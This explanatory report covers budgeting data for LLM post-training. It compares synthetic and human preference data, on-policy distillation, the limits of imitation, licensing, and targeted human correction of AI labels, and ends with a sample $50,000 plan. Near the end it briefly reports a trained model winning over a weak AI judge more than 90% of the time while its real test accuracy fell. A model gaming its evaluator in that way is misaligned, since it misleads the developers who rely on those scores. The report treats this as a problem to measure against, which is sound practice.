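An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars on conversation and within the first $100 on summaries. After that, results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on conversation fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

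Models trained on human data improved slowly, but they kept improving as the budget grew. On conversation, the human dataset HelpSteer3 made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.

Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen won 41% of the summary comparisons without any training, but only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000 to recover its original win rate, and 12,000 (worth $15,600) raised it to 53%, still well below its best result with synthetic data. The researchers suspect that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has without being large enough to improve it.

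The exact budget at which human data becomes worthwhile is unclear. Banerjee and colleagues describe the cost gap on conversation as roughly a hundredfold, but they tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on that task. HelpSteer3 might have matched the AI-made data at $5,000.

They also split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95% split for conversation contained 9,500 human comparisons and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Almost every mixture did worse on average than the better of the two pure sources, and some did worse than both. Llama's mixtures scored between 52% and 56% on summaries. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining human and AI judgements. Both experiments pooled the data, so neither rules out a gain from having people label only carefully chosen examples.

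### How well does this result hold up?

An AI judge might favour models that had learned from another AI judge. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 50 test comparisons for each task. On conversation, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with one 78% of the time and the other 66%. So the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, though with 50 comparisons per task these figures could easily be off by ten points.

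Length bias doesn't seem to explain the result either, because models trained on synthetic conversations gave much shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3 (82 tokens on average compared with 288). A second AI judge agreed with the first 84% of the time on conversation and 66% on summaries, but it belonged to the same Qwen family as the model that labelled the training data, so it is a weak check for shared biases. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used human evaluators and still found AI judgements as useful as human ones.

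A more serious problem is that the human and synthetic datasets differ in their answers as well as in who judged them. AI models also wrote most of the answers in the human datasets, but some of those models were old. The human summary comparisons date from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a 2024 model. Every trained model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so some of the advantage of synthetic data may come from having newer answers to copy. A cleaner experiment would have people judge the synthetic answers too. However, the newer answers are still a benefit to a developer choosing between free old comparisons and cheap new ones.

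The synthetic conversations also had an advantage in format, because the researchers modelled their structure and length on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which supplied the test prompts and reference answers. But training on Anthropic's own human comparisons gave worse results than training on HelpSteer3, so matching the test's format evidently isn't enough to do well.

The trained models and the generator all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used LoRA to save computing. They acknowledge that larger models might respond differently. A stronger generator could well raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, which would push the point where human data becomes worth its cost even further away.

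Varying the price of a human comparison between $1.00 and $1.60 hardly changed the curves, but expert work costs far more. At $40 an hour, a comparison that takes 419 seconds of careful reading costs $4.66, so 10,000 would cost about $46,600. That makes human data look even worse on price, but the experiment can't measure the value of expert judgement because the researchers used only the general part of HelpSteer3 and left out the specialists' work on code and science.

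The budgets don't include the cost of creating the generator and the judge, both of which learned partly from text and examples that people wrote. A single project can reasonably ignore that cost because it can download both models for free. The omission matters more for the claim that AI could replace human data everywhere, because the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have built those two models without human data. The budgets also leave out training costs, which are higher for synthetic data because the same money buys many more examples.

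### What open assistants train on now

Open developers already rely mostly on synthetic data for demonstrations. Tülu 3's mixture for supervised fine-tuning has 939,344 examples. Only 16,632 of these, or 1.8%, come from No Robots and Open Assistant, where people wrote the answers specifically to train assistants. Another 100,000 come from Aya, a multilingual collection that volunteers wrote or corrected, which brings the human-written share to about 12%. Including the older research datasets in FLAN raises it to about 22%. AI models wrote most of the remaining answers, though real users typed some of the prompts.

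Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, concludes that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic datasets have also grown to sizes that no annotation budget could cover. Alpaca's dataset contains about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3's about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, about 10 billion.

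Some developers no longer need a judge for preference comparisons. The research institute Ai2 trained Olmo 3, released in late 2025, partly on pairs of answers in which the preferred one came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. The larger model's answer is usually better, so the developers could label each pair without reading it.

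For some tasks, a program can judge the answers. In maths, a correct answer can serve as the preferred one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions with a precise requirement. For the prompt about the neighbour's dog, a developer could ask a model for one note with the two-sentence limit and another without it. The first becomes the preferred answer and the second the rejected one, and both go into the training data under the prompt that includes the limit. A program can check the number of sentences, but not whether the note will offend the neighbour.

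Tasks with checkable answers suit reinforcement learning particularly well because a program can score each new answer at almost no cost. Tülu 3 used only a short round of this training at the end, while Olmo 3 made it a much larger part of the process, with maths, programming and instruction-following tasks. Someone still has to supply the problems and establish the right answers.

The newest open recipes get more out of a strong model than its finished text. In *on-policy distillation*, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores it token by token. Each token's score is

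$$\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$$

where $\pi_T$ is the probability that the teacher gave to that token and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's. Suppose the student writes "Could you keep him indoors". If the teacher gave "indoors" a probability of 0.4 and the student gave it 0.1, the score is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.01 and the student 0.2, the score is about −3.0 and the word becomes less likely.

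In ordinary imitation, the student sees only the teacher's answers, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Like on-policy comparisons, on-policy distillation gives the student feedback on what it wrote, but it does so for every word and without an annotator. Lambert lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each learned from several specialist teacher models.

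### What imitation doesn't transfer

A model trained on another model's output can easily pick up that model's style without gaining its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues measured both. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and a model trained on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for plain LLaMA to 98% for the trained model.

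Factual accuracy moved in the opposite direction. This table shows the percentage of correct answers to a set of factual questions:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT data | ChatGPT data on similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The imitation models therefore sounded more confident while making more mistakes. One explanation, which Gudibande and colleagues credit to John Schulman and others, is that training a model on answers containing facts it never learned teaches it to guess. Expert human answers could have the same effect, so this isn't purely a weakness of synthetic data.

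The models also learned useful behaviour from ChatGPT. The more of its output they trained on, the less toxic their own text became, because they had learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. The researchers concluded that one group can easily copy the behaviour of another's assistant without paying for annotation, if their base models are equally good.

The finding that imitation doesn't transfer ability now looks too broad. It came from experiments with short chat answers and base models of at most 13 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous and much more varied dataset, and OpenThoughts 3 has about 67 times as many tokens as their largest dataset. Worked solutions also give the student model a method to practise instead of a fact to memorise, and developers now routinely use them to pass on skills in maths and programming.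 Imitation still can't reliably fill gaps in the base model's knowledge, and its results are roughly limited by what the teacher model can do, a limit that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't have.

Synthetic data can also make a model's answers more alike. Banerjee and colleagues found that their generator kept using the same few openings whatever persona it had, so they filtered out stock phrases. The problem isn't unique to synthetic data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the characters, places and plots varied in stories written by models. Fine-tuned models varied less than their base models, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced the variety further. A developer who can afford 100,000 cheap examples therefore has more reason to worry about this than one who can afford 1,000. Lambert recommends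 using several teacher models, filtering strictly, removing duplicates and including some human data, which he thinks largely prevents the worst effects.

### Dependence on other companies' models

A project that relies on a stronger model needs permission to use its output. Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca in 2023 because of LLaMA's licence, inadequate safety measures, and OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competitors. Companies can enforce such terms by cutting off access. Yan reports in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* that ByteDance's account was suspended after the company used GPT data to train its own model.

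According to Lambert, open developers still commonly train on the output of closed models despite these restrictions. A university may accept the legal risk, but a company that sells an assistant could also lose its source of new training data if it lost access to those models.

A model can also be trained without a stronger teacher. Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate its own training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took text that people had already published on the web and had a model write an instruction that each text could answer. The model then chose the best pairs for the next round of training. After two rounds, on a public leaderboard, their version of LLaMA beat every other LLaMA-based model that hadn't learned from a stronger model's output. The answers were still written by people, but the researchers didn't have to commission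 them.

Open models with permissive licences are now the simpler option for most projects. They also make on-policy distillation possible, which needs the teacher's probabilities for each token, whereas a closed service may return only text. The teacher and student often have to split text into the same tokens, which narrows the choice of teacher.

A developer who uses only open models still has to check the licence of every model and dataset involved. Banerjee and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, and their judge's licence allows commercial use. But they plan to release their synthetic data for non-commercial research only, because the list of personas they used to start the conversations has that restriction.

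## How should a limited budget be divided?

A team with little money has to decide how many demonstrations to buy for each comparison, and which examples need a person. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the exact split between demonstrations and comparisons matters less than it might seem, as long as the team includes some of each. Choosing which examples to give to people matters more, because a human judgement adds little when an AI judge would have given the same answer.

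### Demonstrations or comparisons?

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to test how to split a data budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters separately on summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and school maths. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget, and comparisons for DPO made up the rest.

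Below about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew, the best share of comparisons rose, often to 75%. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%, so a poor split could waste a lot of data. In maths, though, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

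These results count examples, so they assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Real prices differ:

| Who does the work | Demonstration | Comparison | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |
| People, from two published estimates | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their maths and instruction-following results for price ratios between 10:1 and 1:5. Once some initial demonstrations had been bought, comparisons were still the better purchase unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. The earlier estimates of $20 for a human demonstration and $4.66 for a careful comparison give a ratio of roughly 4:1, within the range they tested.

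### Why preference training needs some demonstrations first

Training a base model directly on comparisons worked badly. Smaller models improved little, if at all, on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. Using the first 10% of a 10,000-example budget for demonstrations improved results on tests such as school maths by 15 to 20%.

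To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the models' answers to maths problems. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for step-by-step working. DPO discourages the trained model from moving too far from its reference model, so if the reference is the base model, the trained model tends to keep leaving out the working. Weakening the restriction helped slightly. Demonstrations worked better because they changed the reference model, so it already wrote out its steps before DPO began.

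Suppose pens cost £3 each or £10 for four, and the prompt asks for the price of nine. One worked solution reaches £23 and another £27. A comparison teaches the model to prefer the £23 solution, but this doesn't help much if the model would otherwise write only "£27", without any working. A demonstration shows it how to set out the working.

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to predict what a protein does, dividing 20,000 examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

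| Share used for supervised fine-tuning | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.28 |

Here supervised fine-tuning alone was by far the worst choice, but in school maths it was close to the best. A team that doesn't know which pattern its task will follow is safer using both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

### How exact does the split have to be?

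The protein scores barely change between 20% and 60%, and a larger study found the same flatness elsewhere. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the four-task experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best result. A range from 20% to 80% demonstrations would be about that wide. A 10% loss can still matter, since an assistant that could have solved 60% of its problems would solve 54%.

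They also propose choosing the split by testing five on a small model, noting which ones come within 5% of the best, and using the midpoint of that range for the large model. In their tests, the chosen split came within 5% of the best on the larger model 94.3% of the time. At their highest estimate of $0.0003 per example for computing, five runs on 10,000 examples cost $15.

The data for such a test costs more than the computing. One of the five splits is all demonstrations and another is all comparisons, so a team planning to buy 10,000 examples would need 10,000 of each kind, twice its budget. The method therefore makes sense with AI-made or public data, but not with newly commissioned human data. Wang and colleagues also left out budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were too noisy, so a very small project must still rely on the earlier finding that demonstrations come first.

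### Sending people only the likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have an AI model label every comparison and then ask people about the ones it probably got wrong. The difficulty is finding those without already knowing the right answers. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on GPT-4o's choices.
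3. For each pair, the team subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive gap means that the choice fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero suggests a mistake or a hard case.
4. People judge a batch of pairs with low gaps. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human judgements, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones, then returns to step 3.

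With the prompt about the neighbour's dog, which asked for two sentences, some invented pairs might go like this:

| GPT-4o's choice | Gap | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The polite note over the threatening one | +3.1 | The label stays |
| The five-sentence note over the two-sentence one | −0.4 | A person decides |
| An essay on why dogs bark over the polite note | −3.0 | The program reverses the label |

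Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 161,000 conversation pairs and on 93,000 pairs of summaries. They ran the steps on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People judged 6% of all the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The reward model was 89.6% accurate on conversations, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone, and 88.0% accurate on summaries, compared with 78.8%. At $0.67 per judgement, labelling 6% of the conversation pairs would cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for all of them.

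They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each set of labels. Another AI model compared its answers with those of a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Labels | Win rate, conversation | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
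| Human labels only, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels only, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The corrections in the last row are a reason for caution. Xu and colleagues took their "human" judgements from the existing datasets instead of hiring annotators. They first trained a reward model on those judgements and reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% for conversation and 20% for summaries). This probably made the judgements easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would be less consistent, especially on the hard pairs that the method sends them, so a team should expect a smaller gain.

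### How a small team guided millions of labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* did use human annotators, fewer than 20 of them, on a much larger and messier collection. The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or answers written by AI models, and ended up with 26 million they trusted.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, annotators checked some pairs carefully, and AI judges labelled many more. The judges saw up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled, as examples to follow. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. Its mistakes determined what to label next. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, the number of similar new pairs to fetch was at most

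$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight more like it, one with $p = 0.6$ brought in four, and one with $p = 0.9$ brought in one.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model only on pairs that people had verified. They then kept public pairs whose existing label matched the output of this model and of either the main reward model or the AI judges. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the process kept and 92% of those it reversed.

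The human share was tiny. The estimated 78,000 to 117,000 human judgements come to 0.3% to 0.45% of the final 26 million pairs. The paper elsewhere says that people fully verified fewer than 500,000, which would be at most 1.9%. This table shows average scores on tests of reward models after the eight rounds:

| Training data | Labels as they were | With rejected labels reversed and added |
| --- | --- | --- |
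| No curation | 72.2 | – |
| Curation by AI models alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Curation guided by people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting dataset brought no real improvement. With curated data, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 pairs surpassed the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. But the team had spent nine months cleaning the collection those pairs came from, so another project might not be able to produce 290,000 equally good pairs cheaply.

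The reward model also improved more when annotators had more to work with. Its score rose by 0.4 points when they judged from the conversation and the two answers alone, by 1.1 points when they had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines, AI assistants and the full checking procedure. That favours paying for a few more minutes on each pair over buying more quick judgements, though the researchers didn't test having several people label the same pair.

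The better reward model also produced a better assistant. After reinforcement learning with it, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability, versus 34.4 with the team's best earlier reward model.

### Why targeting can work when mixing doesn't

These gains seem to contradict Banerjee and colleagues, who found that splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic comparisons usually did worse than using the better source alone. But RLTHF and Skywork used human judgements to find and correct mistakes in synthetic labels, whereas Banerjee and colleagues added existing human comparisons of other answers, which left every such mistake uncorrected.

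A result from Xu and colleagues helps explain the difference. They selected pairs for people to label as usual, but stopped repeating the human judgements and stopped leaving out doubtful AI labels. After five rounds, accuracy on conversation was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. A few thousand corrections evidently had little effect when many more uncorrected mistakes stayed in the training data. Nobody has yet tried targeted correction on the data of Banerjee and colleagues, who name it as a question for future work.

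Choosing which pairs to label has a more mixed record. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many answers to each prompt and paying for judgements only on the most informative pairs. In the paper's experiments, this gave better results than common selection methods with the same number of labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another selection method during DPO training, with fresh answers from the model at each step. The method had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. This second study used AI models as judges and tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

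Those two studies look for the unlabelled pairs that would teach the model most, which are hard to predict. RLTHF looks for existing labels that are probably wrong, and a team can check those directly by having people judge a small sample.

### A worked budget of $50,000

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives an example of how to divide $50,000 when building a reward model. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the other $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each plus automatic checks on several million pairs at $0.01 each. But the AI labels alone would use up the second $25,000, and checking three million pairs would cost another $30,000. A small project can avoid most of this expense by downloading Skywork's finished reward models.

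The budget below is for an open, general-purpose assistant built on a free base model with about 8 billion parameters. The project's engineers work unpaid. The project hires annotators directly at $40 an hour because even a small contract with a data vendor costs about ten times the whole budget.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human demonstrations | 500 at $20 | $10,000 |
| Targeted human comparisons | 3,000 at $4.66 | $14,000 |
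| Human test set | 500 pairs, three judgements each, at $4.66 | $7,000 |
| Reserve for rejected human work | Half the cost of the items above | $15,500 |
| AI-made data | 10,000 demonstrations and 40,000 comparisons | $500 |
| Computing | Training, generating answers and running the model for annotators | $3,000 |
| Total | | $50,000 |

The AI-made data comes first because it costs little. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic conversations stopped helping after a few hundred dollars' worth, and 40,000 comparisons at their price cost about $408. With 10,500 demonstrations in total, the split is close to the one-to-three ratio that worked well for Raghavendra and colleagues. They trained for one task at a time and stopped at 20,000 examples, so the best ratio for a general assistant could differ. A wide range of splits worked well in the follow-up study, so a moderate error would probably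 do little harm.

The 3,000 targeted comparisons are based on RLTHF, where some 3,200 human judgements raised accuracy from 75.0% to 82.7% in one experiment on about 40,000 conversation pairs. The price allows seven minutes per pair, enough to look up a doubtful claim, because Skywork's annotators helped most when they had tools. The altered labels in RLTHF make this part of the plan very uncertain, so the team should start with a trial. For $1,400, people can judge 150 pairs that the method selects and 150 random ones. If they overturn half of the AI labels in the first group and a quarter in the second, the method is finding mistakes. If the rates are similar, the team should keep the remaining $12,600 for demonstrations of tasks that its model fails.

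The case for buying the 500 human demonstrations is the weakest, so they are the first item to cut if money runs short. AI-written demonstrations can teach the model to answer in the right format, and human ones are worth buying only for behaviour that the AI-written ones lack, such as the project's own approach to sensitive requests. LIMA's improvement from 30 added conversations suggests that a few examples of a missing behaviour can be enough to teach it.

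Spending on the test set is easier to justify. In some of Oh and colleagues' runs, a weak AI judge preferred the trained model more than 90% of the time, while the model's accuracy on standard tests fell by over ten points. Human judgements on 500 pairs give a win rate accurate to within about four points, and free standard tests can show whether the model has lost other abilities.

The $15,500 reserve is enough to replace a third of the human work if the team rejects that much. Any money left over could buy more targeted comparisons, up to 3,300 if the whole reserve is available. RLTHF reached 87.6% with about 6,400 comparisons in total, though the first round added the most. The computing estimate easily covers DPO, where one run on 40,000 pairs costs about $12, but could be too low for reinforcement learning.

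A medical or legal assistant would need a different plan. At $90 an hour for an expert, $14,000 buys only about 1,300 seven-minute comparisons, fewer than RLTHF used in its first round. The same money would pay an expert to spend about 155 hours writing rubrics, which can be used to grade every new answer the model produces. Rubrics may well be the better purchase, but none of these experiments compares the two.
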